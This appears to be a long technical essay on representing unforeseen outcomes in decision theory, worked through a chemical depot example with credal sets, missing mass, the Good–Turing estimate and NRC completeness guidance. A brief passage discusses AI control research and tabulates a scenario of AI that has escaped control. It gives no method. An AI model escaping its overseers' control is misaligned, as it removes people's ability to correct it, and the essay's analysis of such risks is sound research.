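Smets keeps m(∅) while evidence is coming in, but normalises when a decision is due. His method divides the mass of each set equally among its members and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A normal year, a leak and a fire then each have probability 1/3, so the expected loss is (0 + 10 + 100)/3, or about 37. This calculation assigns no loss to the mass on the empty set. The owner could check m(∅) separately and investigate whenever it is high, but has to do so before calculating an expected loss.

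m(∅) is also ambiguous. It would be just as high if one inspector had made a mistake, say because someone had refilled the leaking drum before the visit. Further evidence can never lower it, because the empty set shares no outcome with any other set. Over a long series of slightly inconsistent reports, m(∅) tends towards 1 even if the list is complete.

### A cell for whatever has not been seen

*Probability kinematics* is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for evidence that changes the probabilities of some events without making any of them certain. It divides Ω into non-overlapping cells, gives each cell a new probability and keeps the old proportions within each cell. Jeffrey let the person choose the new probabilities. Caprio and Gong (2021), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, use the data to determine the cells and most of their probabilities.

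Each distinct value in the data gets a cell, and one last cell holds everything in Ω that has not been seen. After n observations, a value seen k times has an empirical probability of k/(n + 1), which leaves 1/(n + 1) for the last cell. In Caprio and Gong's example, the data are 1, 5, 5, 7 and 8. The value 5 gets 2/6, and the other three values and the last cell get 1/6 each. If the next observation is 11, it moves from the last cell to a cell of its own. The cell for 5 then has 2/7, and every other cell has 1/7.

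The new probability of a cell is a weighted average,

β × (its old probability) + (1 − β) × (its empirical probability),

where the person chooses β. One natural choice is C/(C + n), which treats the old distribution as if it rested on C observations. To update a credal set, one applies the rule to each of its extreme points and takes all mixtures of the results.

Suppose a new depot has had eight normal years and one leak. The last cell then contains only "fire", with an empirical probability of 1/10. If β is 1/2 and the old probability of a fire lay between 0.001 and 0.004, the new one lies between 0.0505 and 0.052. If there is a fire in the tenth year, every outcome in Ω has occurred, so the last cell is empty and Caprio and Gong's formula gives it probability 0. The reserve then disappears even if Ω leaves out some possible outcomes.

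The last cell holds outcomes that are in Ω but have not occurred yet, so it was never a place for the toxic gas. Each discovery refines that cell and leaves Ω unchanged. Ω can be infinite, in which case the last cell never empties. The initial distribution must give every outcome in Ω a positive probability. If some outcomes start at 0, Caprio and Gong suggest moving a tiny amount of probability to them, spread evenly, but this works only for outcomes already in Ω.

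In a variant from Caprio and Mukherjee (2020), *Ergodic Theorems in Dynamic Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, the last cell holds the values that have not been observed, which can include values already known to be possible. Its probability is 1 minus the probabilities of the observed values. In their example, each run consists of ten trials that each succeed with probability 0.8, and three runs have given 3, 5 and 7 successes. Together these values have probability 0.229, so the last cell gets 0.771. It includes 8 successes, the most probable result.

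The last cell contains only outcomes in Ω, so it has a well-defined loss, the average loss of the unseen outcomes weighted by their old proportions. At the depot before the first fire, that loss is 100. This is the only device so far whose reserve needs no extra assumption about the loss, because the reserve covers only listed outcomes.

### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

A *sub-probability* on Ω gives each outcome a nonnegative number, and these numbers add up to at most 1. The amount by which they fall short of 1 is the *missing mass*. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli (2020), in *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, note that each sub-probability on Ω corresponds to exactly one distribution on Ω with an extra element, ⋆, which receives the missing mass. A set of sub-probabilities is therefore a credal set with a residual outcome, written in different notation. Theories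 differ in what ⋆ means and what loss they attach to it.

Mio and colleagues study computer programs that make some choices at random, leave others open and may terminate. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin, continues to a state called "leak" on heads and terminates on tails. "Leak" has probability 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is the probability of terminating. The missing probability grows over successive steps. If the first step terminates with probability 0.1, and the second, when reached, with probability 0.2, the probability of terminating by the end of the second step is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

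Mio and colleagues examine two rules for programs that may terminate. Under the "bottom" rule, an open choice between doing x and terminating is equivalent to doing x. Any set that contains a sub-probability then also contains every smaller one, which makes the set *closed downward*. Under the "black-hole" rule, a step with any random chance of terminating, however small, is equivalent to terminating. Together, the rules remove the members with missing mass from any set that has at least one full distribution. In the depot example, they would remove exactly the members that hold something in reserve. Mio and colleagues note that the black-hole rule doesn't suit every model, and they build a second theory without it.

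Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, arrived at almost the same sets while extending infra-Bayesianism to agents that are part of the physical world. They call a sub-probability a *contribution*. Their hypotheses are closed, convex, downward-closed sets of contributions that include at least one full distribution, and the expected loss under a set Θ is

the maximum over θ in Θ of Σ θ(x) L(x).

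The sum includes only the listed outcomes, so missing mass adds a loss of 0. In the equivalent version with utilities between 0 and 1, the missing mass counts as utility 1, the best possible result.

This convention makes sense there because the missing mass belongs to outcomes that contradict the policy being evaluated. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only those contributions that put all their mass on outcomes consistent with it. If a distribution gives probability 0.7 to outcomes in which the agent acts differently, the agent removes that 0.7, and 0.3 remains. The agent plans for the worst case, which the removed outcomes shouldn't make worse, and giving them no loss ensures that they don't.

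### The loss on the missing mass

The same convention gives the wrong answer if the missing mass stands for unlisted harm. Suppose the owner reserves 0.02 by multiplying every distribution in the engineer's credal set by 0.98. The upper expected loss falls from 0.9 to

0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882.

Admitting that something unforeseen might happen has made the depot look safer. Closing the set downward doesn't change this, because no listed loss is negative and so a smaller sub-probability can't give a larger expected loss. If the owner instead assigns a loss of 1,000 to the missing mass, the upper expected loss is about 20.9, the same as for the toxic gas.

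This matters for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that aims to prove limits on the harm AI systems can do. In an appendix of open questions in *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asks how the programme's mathematical models should represent "epistemic conservatism", which roughly means not claiming more than one knows. He argues that probability alone is not enough, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities. He wants to combine probability with open choices and with *partiality*, where a model may give no result, and he asks whether the constructions of Mio and colleagues and of Kosoy and Appel can be unified.

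Dalrymple equates partiality with "nontermination", a computation that never finishes. In Mio and colleagues' paper, by contrast, ⋆ stands for termination, and in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* the shortfall can come from a conflict with the agent's policy. The mathematics is nearly the same in all three cases, but neither it nor the question in the appendix determines what loss the missing mass should carry. If the missing mass means that the model makes no prediction, a loss of 0 is the least conservative choice.

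The wording of a safety requirement can have the same effect as a loss of 0. With ordinary distributions, "the probability of a leak or a fire is at most 0.054" and "the probability of a normal year is at least 0.946" are equivalent. They are not equivalent when 2% of the mass is missing, because the probability of a leak or a fire is still at most 0.054, but the probability of a normal year can be as low as 0.98 × 0.946, or 0.927. An upper bound on the probability of the listed harms therefore leaves out the missing mass, while a lower bound on the probability of the safe outcomes counts all of it as potentially harmful.

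The owner should use the lower bound on the probability of a normal year. If the set is closed downward, however, this bound is always 0, because the set contains the sub-probability that gives each outcome 0. To get a useful lower bound, the owner has to limit the missing mass to some ε, as in the credal set with a residual outcome.

| Device | Who or what sets the reserve | How it updates | Loss it carries |
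|---|---|---|---|
| Shackle's residual hypothesis | The decision-maker's judgement of surprise | A discovery gets its own degree and the others stay the same | None until someone describes the outcome |
| Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario | The analyst | Discoveries take probability from "other", then from the listed scenarios | A damage the analyst must supply |
| Credal set with a residual outcome | The modeller, by choosing ε | Bayes' rule for each member; a discovery splits the residual outcome | A loss M the modeller must supply |
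| Karni and Vierø's residual outcome | The person's choices between bets | The old outcomes keep their ratios after a discovery | A utility inferred from the same choices |
| Smets's open-world belief functions | Conflict between pieces of evidence | More evidence can raise it but never lower it | None, because normalising removes it before a decision |
| Caprio and Gong's last cell | The data, the old distribution and β | A new value splits the cell, which gets 0 once it is empty | The average loss of the unseen outcomes in Ω |
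| Mio and colleagues' sub-probabilities | The program's chance of terminating | It accumulates from step to step | None specified |
| Contributions in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* | The hypothesis and the agent's policy | Outcomes inconsistent with the policy lose their mass | 0, the best possible result |

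## How much does a residual outcome guarantee?

A credal set with a residual outcome gives the depot's owner a finite worst case only if the owner can put upper limits on both the probability and the loss of whatever the list leaves out. The worst case is then easy to calculate. Using it to choose between actions, or updating it on evidence, requires further assumptions that are harder to defend.

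### The basic bound

Let U be the upper expected loss over the listed outcomes, ε the upper probability of the residual outcome r, and L the most that r can cost. (L replaces the M of earlier sections and no longer stands for the loss of each listed outcome.) Assume that L is larger than U. If r has probability n and costs ℓ, with n ≤ ε and ℓ ≤ L, then for every p in the credal set

(1 − n) E_p(loss) + nℓ ≤ (1 − n)U + nL = U + n(L − U).

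The right-hand side grows with n, so it is largest at n = ε. Hence

upper expected loss = (1 − ε)U + εL.

One member of the extended set attains this value, so lowering the bound requires more information. That member combines the listed distribution whose expected loss is U with a residual outcome that has probability ε and loss L.

For the depot, U is 0.9. If ε is 0.01 and L is 1,000, the upper expected loss is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.891. If L is 1,000,000, it is about 10,001. If L has no limit, the upper expected loss has no bound for any ε above 0.

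As with the toxic gas, almost all of the 10.891 comes from ε and L. To keep the residual outcome from adding more than 1 to the upper expected loss, the owner would need an ε of about one in a thousand if L is 1,000, and about one in a million if L is a million.

A residual outcome gives a more useful bound on probabilities than on losses. For an event's probability, L is 1 and needs no estimate. The upper probability that something goes wrong, listed or not, is 0.99 × 0.054 + 0.01, or about 0.063. *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) gives the same formula, (1 − ε)P(A) + ε, for a credal set built around a single distribution P. A regulator who asks only how often the depot will have a bad year can therefore get a usable answer by specifying only ε for the residual outcome. The owner has to set money aside, so he or she also needs an estimate of L for the loss.

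The owner can also divide the reserve. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) calculates an upper expectation from a belief function by giving each set of outcomes the value of its worst member. The owner might reserve 0.009 for unlisted harms of up to 1,000 and 0.001 for harms of up to 100,000. The upper expected loss is then 0.891 + 9 + 100, or about 110. Dividing the reserve helps only if the owner has some reason to think the larger harms are rarer.

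### Run the depot or close it?

If closing the depot costs 5 a year under every listed outcome, running it is better by 4.1 to 4.8 under every distribution in the engineer's credal set. With a residual outcome added, at ε = 0.01 and L = 1,000, the expected loss lies between about 0.2 and 10.9 if the depot runs, and between 4.95 and 14.95 if it closes.

These intervals overlap, but that doesn't yet make the choice unclear, because the owner should compare the two actions under the same distribution. If r has probability n under both actions, the advantage of running is

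(1 − n)(5 − E_p(loss of running)) + n(ℓ_close − ℓ_run),

where ℓ_close and ℓ_run are the losses that r brings under each action. If r costs the same either way, the last term is 0 and the advantage is at least 0.99 × 4.1, or 4.06. Running wins under every distribution, however large L is.

If the two losses can differ freely, the advantage of running ranges from 4.06 − 10 = −5.94 to 0.99 × 4.8 + 10 = 14.75, so neither action is better under every distribution.

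Between these extremes, the owner might know something about the difference between the two losses. Running the depot stays better under every distribution as long as the loss from an unlisted harm is at most about 406 greater with the depot running than with it closed (0.99 × 4.1 / 0.01 = 405.9). The owner can use this limit without knowing L.

Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose this kind of limit in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* and call it a *bounded variation* assumption. They add a residual state to the listed ones and give each state a weight between 0 and 1, its "degree of membership", for how far it belongs on the list. The weights are not probabilities and don't have to add up to 1. In their theory, too, the action preferred on the listed states stays preferred if its advantage there exceeds the residual state's weight times its largest possible disadvantage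 in the residual state.

A limit of 406 might come from knowledge of the site. A sinkhole under the depot would do much the same damage whether or not the depot was open, so it hardly affects the choice. If the owner could show that at most a tenth of r's probability belonged to harms that depend on the choice, those harms could reduce the advantage of running by at most 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, and running would be the better choice. But closing may also cause unforeseen harms, since drums can decay unnoticed in an empty building.

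Dominitz and Manski use their assumption to interpret the *precautionary principle*, which favours well-understood options over ones open to unpleasant surprises. Their example is climate policy. They think the true state may be one that none of the climate models compared in earlier studies covers, and in which every policy does worse than expected. Policies that cut emissions slowly might then be the worst affected. In the depot example, closing is better under every distribution if r has a probability of exactly 0.01 and costs at least about 475 more with the depot running than with it closed.

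A credal set in which r's probability can be anything from 0 to ε never supports that conclusion. One of its members gives r probability 0, and under it running is better than closing by at least 4.1, however bad an unlisted harm might be. Someone who wants to justify closing in this way also needs a lower bound above 0 on r's probability.

### How the decision rule changes the verdict

When neither action is better under every distribution, the choice depends on the decision rule. *Maximality* permits every action that no other action beats under every distribution. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2022) describes such a rule as finding the actions that cannot be rejected on the available information, which need not be optimal. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest possible shortfall against the alternative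 is smallest.

| Extra cost of an unlisted harm if the depot runs | Probability of r | Maximality | Largest regret: running, closing | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.01 | Run | 0, 4.8 | Run |
| −1,000 to 400 | 0 to 0.01 | Run | 0, 14.8 | Run |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 0 to 0.01 | Either | 5.9, 14.8 | Run |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 0.01 | Either | 5.9, 4.8 | Close |
| 500 to 1,000 | Exactly 0.01 | Close | 5.9, 0 | Close |

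Minimax regret always gives an answer here, but the answer can depend on rough guesses. In the fourth row, lowering the top of the range from 1,000 to 880 would change the recommendation from closing to running.

A rule that minimises the upper expected loss is even less sensitive to the unknown. With the same ε and L for both actions, r adds 10 to each upper expected loss, so the actions rank in the same order as they would without r. Keeping the depot open is chosen because its upper expected loss is 10.891, against 14.95 for the other action.

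Dominitz and Manski's version of minimax regret can disagree with the one in the table. Suppose every distribution in the engineer's set has a weight of 1, the residual state has a weight of 0.01, and either action could cost up to 1,000 more than the other in that state. Closing then has a maximum weighted regret of 4.8 on the listed states and 10 on the residual state. For running, the maximums are 0 and 10. Dominitz and Manski's rule scores each action by the larger of its two figures instead of their sum, so the actions tie at 10 even though running is cheaper in every listed case.

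### When nobody can limit the difference

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies similar reasoning to the much larger choice of how to do the most good for everyone, including in the far future. Each strategy gets a set of expected values, one for every plausible way of assigning probabilities and values to possible futures. A catch-all stands for the futures nobody has thought of. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every such assignment, and DiGiovanni argues that we can never show this.

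His worked example is research on AI control, which tries to stop AI systems from doing harm even if their aims are bad. These are two of the combinations of guesses that he considers plausible:

| Who or what shapes the future | Value | Change in probability, first case | Change in probability, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has escaped control | 0 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Benevolent humans | 0.6 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
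| Malevolent humans | −0.1 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Every other possibility | 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Total change in expected value | | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |

The research looks slightly good in one case and bad in the other. AI that has escaped control has a value of 0 here, so the research's expected value changes sign only because the research takes more probability from "every other possibility" in the second case. At the depot, the problem came from what r costs under each action, whereas here the action changes the residual's probability and leaves its value the same.

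In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) responds to the objection that unknown effects cancel out because they are as likely to favour one strategy as another. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which strategy they favour doesn't make them exactly balanced. A newly discovered effect should also change our view of the effects still undiscovered, and that breaks the balance. For example, after learning that a stored powder can give off toxic gas, the depot's owner has some reason to suspect that storing chemicals causes other unlisted harms, which counts against running.

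This reply shows that the balance is fragile, but it doesn't show that the difference has no limit. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare actions when they understand the situation well enough that the verdict doesn't depend on arbitrary ways of filling in the details. An engineer might understand one chemical depot that well. DiGiovanni's argument is much stronger for the total consequences of an action over the whole future, where it is hard to see what could serve the same purpose as the limit of 406.

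In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the winning entries did not significantly change the judges' minds, though DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

Several essays criticise maximality. *A Note Against the Maximality Rule* (2026) objects that the rule uses only the ends of an interval. If the probability that some policy helps is between 0.45 and 0.65, most of the interval favours the policy, but maximality treats it like a coin toss. Magnus Vinding proposes measuring how much better one action is than another by dividing the distance between the midpoints of their intervals by the sum of the half-widths. For the depot this gives (9.95 − 5.54) / (5.35 + 5), or about 0.43 in favour of running, where 1 would mean that the intervals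 just touch. With L at a million, it falls to about 0.0004.

In the depot example, the measure is still 0.43 when an unlisted harm causes the same loss under both actions, even though running is then better under every distribution. This flaw arises because two separate intervals don't show which losses occur together. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, suggests taking the midpoint of the *differences* instead. That would avoid the problem, but he notes that such a rule can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

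Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) points out that maximality can permit an action that is never the best. Suppose the loss from closing half the depot is always 1 more than the average of the losses from running it and closing it. If unlisted losses can differ freely between running and closing, neither beats half-closing under every distribution, so maximality permits half-closing when those are the only alternatives. But tossing a coin between running and closing has an expected loss 1 lower than half-closing under every distribution. The coin toss therefore rules out half-closing, but it leaves the choice between running and closing open. In the comments on the essay, Thornley conceded that his practical test for finding such actions doesn't work.

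In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) instead set aside the consequences about which we are clueless. In one version, we leave out the people for whom we can't tell which action is better, and decide by the interests of the rest. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that this version can lead us to choose an action that is worse in every state, and that all their versions can produce circular rankings. The depot example suggests another problem. If unlisted harms would fall only on the neighbours, the owner may be clueless about what is best for them but sure that keeping the depot open saves money. The owner would then leave the neighbours out of the decision and keep the depot open because nobody knows what it might do to them.

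### How evidence inflates the reserve

So far r has stood for an unlisted *outcome*, something that might happen in a given year. The owner may also have missed a *process* that is already producing the data, such as a slow reaction inside the drums that affects a pressure gauge. If a year ends in a leak, r did not happen that year. If r has the same unknown chance every year, and that chance is at most 0.01, then no record of normal years, leaks and fires can raise its upper probability for next year above 0.01. But such a record doesn't rule out an unlisted process, because the process can produce readings that look entirely ordinary.

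Suppose the gauge reads "high" or "low" each day, and every listed process gives each reading probability 1/2, independently of the other days. Any particular record of k readings then has probability (1/2)^k under every listed process. The unlisted process starts with a probability between 0 and 0.01, and the owner has no idea how probable any record is under it.

The usual way to update a credal set is the *generalised Bayes rule*, which applies Bayes' rule to every member and reports the lowest and highest results. The highest comes from the member that starts the unlisted process at 0.01 and makes the actual record certain under it:

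upper probability after k readings = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1/2)^k).

| Readings | Lower probability of an unlisted process | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.9999 |

The lower probability stays at 0 because some members of the credal set start at 0. If the unlisted process can cause a loss of 1,000, and the readings carry no information about leaks and fires, the upper expected loss rises from 10.9 to about 912 in ten days.

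The owner knows on the first morning that the upper probability will be 0.91 after ten readings, whatever the gauge shows. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) describes this widening, called *dilation*, as a notable feature of the generalised Bayes rule.

A similar calculation can be sound. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) describes a bag of 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses ten heads in a row. The probability that it is the unfair coin rises from about 0.01 to 0.91, the same numbers as for the gauge. But a single tail would have ruled out the unfair coin, whereas nothing the gauge shows could rule out the unlisted process, because the owner can fit it to the readings after seeing them.

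Owhadi and colleagues show that when observations come from a continuous range, even slight freedom of this kind can lead two people with almost identical models to opposite conclusions from the same data. They say Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The gauge has only two readings, but this result doesn't necessarily protect the owner, because it concerns models that all stay close to an original one, and an unlisted process need not be close to that model.

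### What defenders can reply

The simplest reply is to cap the loss. A cap of 1,000 holds however probable the unlisted process becomes. But after twenty readings the upper expected loss is 999.9, so the small initial ε no longer helps, and the owner has to be willing to plan for almost the full 1,000. An owner who can't find a real cap could measure harm on a scale that stops at 1,000, but the calculation would then treat a harm of 5,000 and a harm of a million as equally bad.

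Defenders can also restrict the likelihoods. Suppose the unlisted process can make each reading at most 10% more probable than the listed processes do. The upper probability of the unlisted process is only 0.026 after ten readings, but it passes one half after 49 and reaches 0.99 after 100. A limit on each observation only delays the collapse, unless it leaves no freedom in the likelihoods. Owhadi and colleagues find the same pattern in a different problem.

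Limiting the likelihood of the *whole record* works better. If the unlisted process can make the record at most ten times as probable as the listed processes do, its upper probability never rises above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99), or about 0.09. But strong evidence can't raise it further either. Even if the gauge read "high" every day for a year, the owner would still put the upper probability of an unlisted process at 0.09. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are "antagonistic" requirements, and this example supports their conclusion.

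A stricter restriction is to make the alternative process state its probabilities before the data arrive. Let q(x) be the probability it gives to a record x, and P(x) the probability under the listed processes. If a listed process is at work, the average of q(x)/P(x) is

Σ P(x) × q(x)/P(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

A ratio that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1/99 chance of reaching 99. Raising the alternative from 0.01 to one half takes a ratio of 99, so the owner would be misled that badly at most about once in a hundred times. This bound justifies the unfair coin's 0.91. But the guarantee covers only processes with stated probabilities, which are the listed ones.

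The remaining reply is to use the reserve as an alarm instead of a bound. The owner calculates with the listed processes and watches for signs that none of them fits. Statisticians do something similar with *specification tests*. As Dominitz and Manski explain, such a test compares two estimates that should agree in the long run if the model is right and differ if it is wrong. The owner could estimate the number of leaks from incident reports and again from missing stock. A large gap would suggest a problem with the model or the records.

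An alarm avoids the runaway upper probability because the owner decides beforehand what will set it off. If the rule is "ten identical readings in a row", a listed process sets it off in any given ten days with probability 2/1,024, or about 0.002. A process that makes the gauge read "high" 90% of the time sets it off with probability 0.35, so the alarm would miss it in ten days about two times in three. A process that makes the readings alternate would never set it off, and neither would groundwater pollution that doesn't affect the gauge.

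The owner must also decide what to do when the alarm sounds. Dominitz and Manski note that researchers who study specification tests don't explore what a failed test implies for decisions. Closing the depot at once may not be safe, because its cost of 5 is known only for the listed outcomes, and the alarm is a reason to doubt that list.

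## What evidence could limit the probability of an unlisted outcome?

The depot's owner needs a value for ε, the upper probability of the residual outcome. The obvious source is the company's records, which cover 10,000 depot-years and contain no outcome other than a normal year, a leak or a fire. The owner could also commission an engineering study of what the list leaves out, or ask people who know the site.

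### A record without surprises

Let q be the probability that a year brings something unlisted, and assume that q is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without an unlisted outcome is (1 − q)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on q, we find the value at which such a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

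Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 10,000 depot-years it gives a bound of 0.0003. The probability wheel gave the same figure earlier by coincidence, since the 3 there was the number of kinds of year in the records. A bound of one in a million needs about three million depot-years, which would take the company's 500 depots 6,000 years. A 99.9% bound is 6.9/n, and a single unlisted outcome in the record raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

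Counting in days doesn't lower the yearly bound. The same record contains 3.65 million depot-days, so the bound is less than one in a million per day, which adds up to the same 0.0003 over a year.

The 95% means that if q were above 3/n, a record with no unlisted outcomes would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that q is below 3/n, which would require a prior for q. An owner who sets ε to 3/n ignores the possibility that the record was clean by luck.

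Independence is doubtful too, because the depots share suppliers, procedures and weather. If an unlisted outcome would affect all 500 depots in the same year, the company has 20 independent trials instead of 10,000, and the bound is 0.14.

The records also omit surprises that nobody noticed. If people notice only one unlisted outcome in ten, the upper bound on the probability is ten times higher, at 0.003. If nobody measures groundwater pollution, the records provide no bound for it.

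### When the list comes from the same record

The rule of three requires a list fixed before the trials began. If a clerk compiles the list from the records, no recorded year can fall outside it, so the absence of unlisted years is no evidence that they are improbable. If there were a million equally probable kinds of year, a record of 10,000 years would contain about 9,950 of them, and the clerk would list them all. The next year would still have a 0.99 probability of being an unlisted kind, but the rule of three, misapplied to this list, would give an upper bound of 0.0003.

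The *Good–Turing estimate* is an estimate of the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet occurred. Statisticians call this total the *missing mass*, a term also used for the shortfall of a sub-probability, which is unrelated. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the estimate while trying to break Germany's Enigma ciphers.

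The estimate is the share of observations whose kind has occurred exactly once. Among Walley's six marbles, only red occurred once, so the estimate is 1/6. This works because each marble can be treated as the next observation after the other five, and only the red one would have shown a new colour. In the example with a million kinds of year, almost every recorded kind would occur once, so the estimate would be close to the correct 0.99.

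An estimate from six marbles is obviously shaky. In 2000 David McAllester and Robert Schapire proved a confidence bound that holds for every distribution. With M for the missing mass and G for the Good–Turing estimate from n independent observations, they showed that with probability at least 1 − δ,

M ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) √(ln(3/δ) / n).

Later inequalities give a smaller constant, and the argument is short:

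- The average of M is never higher than the average of G.
- M exceeds its own average by more than t with probability at most e^(−nt²), a result that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) takes from work by McAllester and Luis Ortiz and by later researchers.
- Changing one observation changes the number of kinds seen once by at most 2. By a standard inequality, G therefore falls short of its average by more than t with probability at most e^(−nt²/2).

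Allowing each of the two errors a probability of δ/2 and adding them up gives

M ≤ G + (1 + √2) √(ln(2/δ) / n).

For six marbles the right-hand side is above 1, so the bound is useless. In the company's records no kind of year occurs exactly once, so G is 0 and the 95% bound is 0.046, or 0.092 with McAllester and Schapire's constant. Even the smaller figure is about 150 times what the rule of three gives for a list fixed in advance, and n would have to be about 21 trillion to bring it down to one in a million. The bound is loose for a record in which nothing occurred only once because it has to hold whatever G turns out to be.

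The owner can do better by splitting the record. A clerk writes the list from 5,000 randomly chosen depot-years without looking at the rest. If every outcome in the other 5,000 is on the list, the rule of three applies to them and gives an upper bound of 0.0006 on the probability of an unlisted outcome.

Either way, someone must decide when two years count as the same kind. If years are described in full detail, no two are alike, so each would be its own kind and G would be 1. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate to such data by counting observations that have no other observation within a chosen distance r. The choice of r then matters as much as the clerk's filing system did for the probability wheel.

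### What no estimator can learn

If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of 0 has an absolute error of only one in a million but a relative error of 100%. The relative error can matter to a safety engineer, who may need to know whether a danger has a probability of one in a million or one in a billion.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator of the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample, achieves a small relative error for every distribution, however much data it uses. The proof starts with outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. From some point on, it splits each of these probabilities between two outcomes, either 1 to 3 or 3 to 1. Two distributions that differ in one of these splits can produce the same sample even though their missing masses are in the ratio 7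 to 5. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. The chance of such a sample stays above a fixed level at a series of sample sizes that keeps doubling, so more data never removes the problem.

The error they prove is modest. The two missing masses differ by a factor of 1.4, and the guaranteed chance of the confusing sample is only 2 in 10,000, though they say they made little effort to improve their constants. The theorem also doesn't rule out upper bounds such as 3/n. But n trials without an unlisted outcome can't justify a much lower bound, because an unlisted outcome with probability 1/n fails to appear in n trials about 37% of the time.

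Mossel and Ohannessian note that the Good–Turing estimate achieves a small relative error for *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which rare kinds are so numerous that new ones keep turning up. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) likewise concludes that some assumption of this sort about the distribution is necessary. But a heavy-tailed distribution would produce many kinds seen only once, and the company's records contain none. The estimate is therefore less accurate when surprises are rare, as a safety engineer hopes they are.

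### When the future differs from the record

All these bounds assume that next year comes from the same distribution as the recorded years. In *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, Smithson says in a reply to a reader that once a process stops being stationary, its past becomes less useful for prediction and may be irrelevant. Tests for stationarity can detect a change that has already affected the data, but not one the owner is about to make.

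If the company covers its yards to keep rain off the powder, its 10,000 depot-years of records are all from uncovered yards, so the bound on q for covered yards starts again at 1. The bound falls to about 3/m after m depot-years without an unlisted outcome. The 500 depots would need 20 years to bring it back to 0.0003.

Part of the old bound survives if the new policy seldom makes a difference. Let c be an upper bound on the probability that, in a given year, the new policy leads to different actions from the old one. In every other year the outcome is what it would have been anyway, so

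q under the new policy ≤ q under the old policy + c.

A new rule for handling wet drums might apply in at most one year in a hundred, so c is 0.01. The bound is then 0.0003 + 0.01 = 0.0103, almost all of which comes from c. Covering the yard affects every year, so c is 1 and the bound no longer limits the probability. A system that keeps adjusting its own policy as it learns has the same problem after every adjustment.

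### How nuclear regulators treat missing scenarios

Nuclear engineers estimate the probabilities of accidents that are far too rare for the rule of three to give a useful bound. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so even a record with no surprises would only give an upper bound of about 0.00015 per reactor-year. Engineers instead use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which combines the frequencies of initiating events, such as a burst pipe, with the probabilities that equipment and operators fail to contain them. One of its main results is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's core.

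*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects plant operators to deal with whatever a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) omits. It calls the uncertainty from these omissions *completeness uncertainty*. Some omissions are known, for example when a plant has no model of earthquakes or of accidents during shutdown. Others are unknown because nobody has recognised the danger.

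For a known omission, the operator can extend the model or show that the omission doesn't matter. Sometimes a qualitative argument is enough, since an avalanche can't hit a plant in the middle of a desert. Otherwise the operator estimates how often the event happens and compares the result with a threshold. Drouin and colleagues give these examples for leaving out an initiating event:

| Mean frequency per reactor-year | Other conditions |
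|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Under 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and core damage would require at least two trains of safety systems to fail independently |
| Below 1 in 10 million | Under 1% of that frequency, and the event doesn't directly damage the core or defeat the containment |
| Below 1 in 100 million | None |

An analyst could abuse such thresholds by dividing one serious scenario into many small ones and dropping each of them. The guidance therefore also limits the total. Each omitted accident sequence should contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard, and all omitted sequences together should contribute less than 5%.

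When a realistic estimate would take too much work, the operator can use a *bounding analysis*, which assumes the worst. For example, the operator could assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that the sprinklers never work. But Drouin and colleagues define the bound as the worst "credible" outcome among the known ones, meaning one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. Before the chemist's visit, the depot's toxic gas would not have counted as credible.

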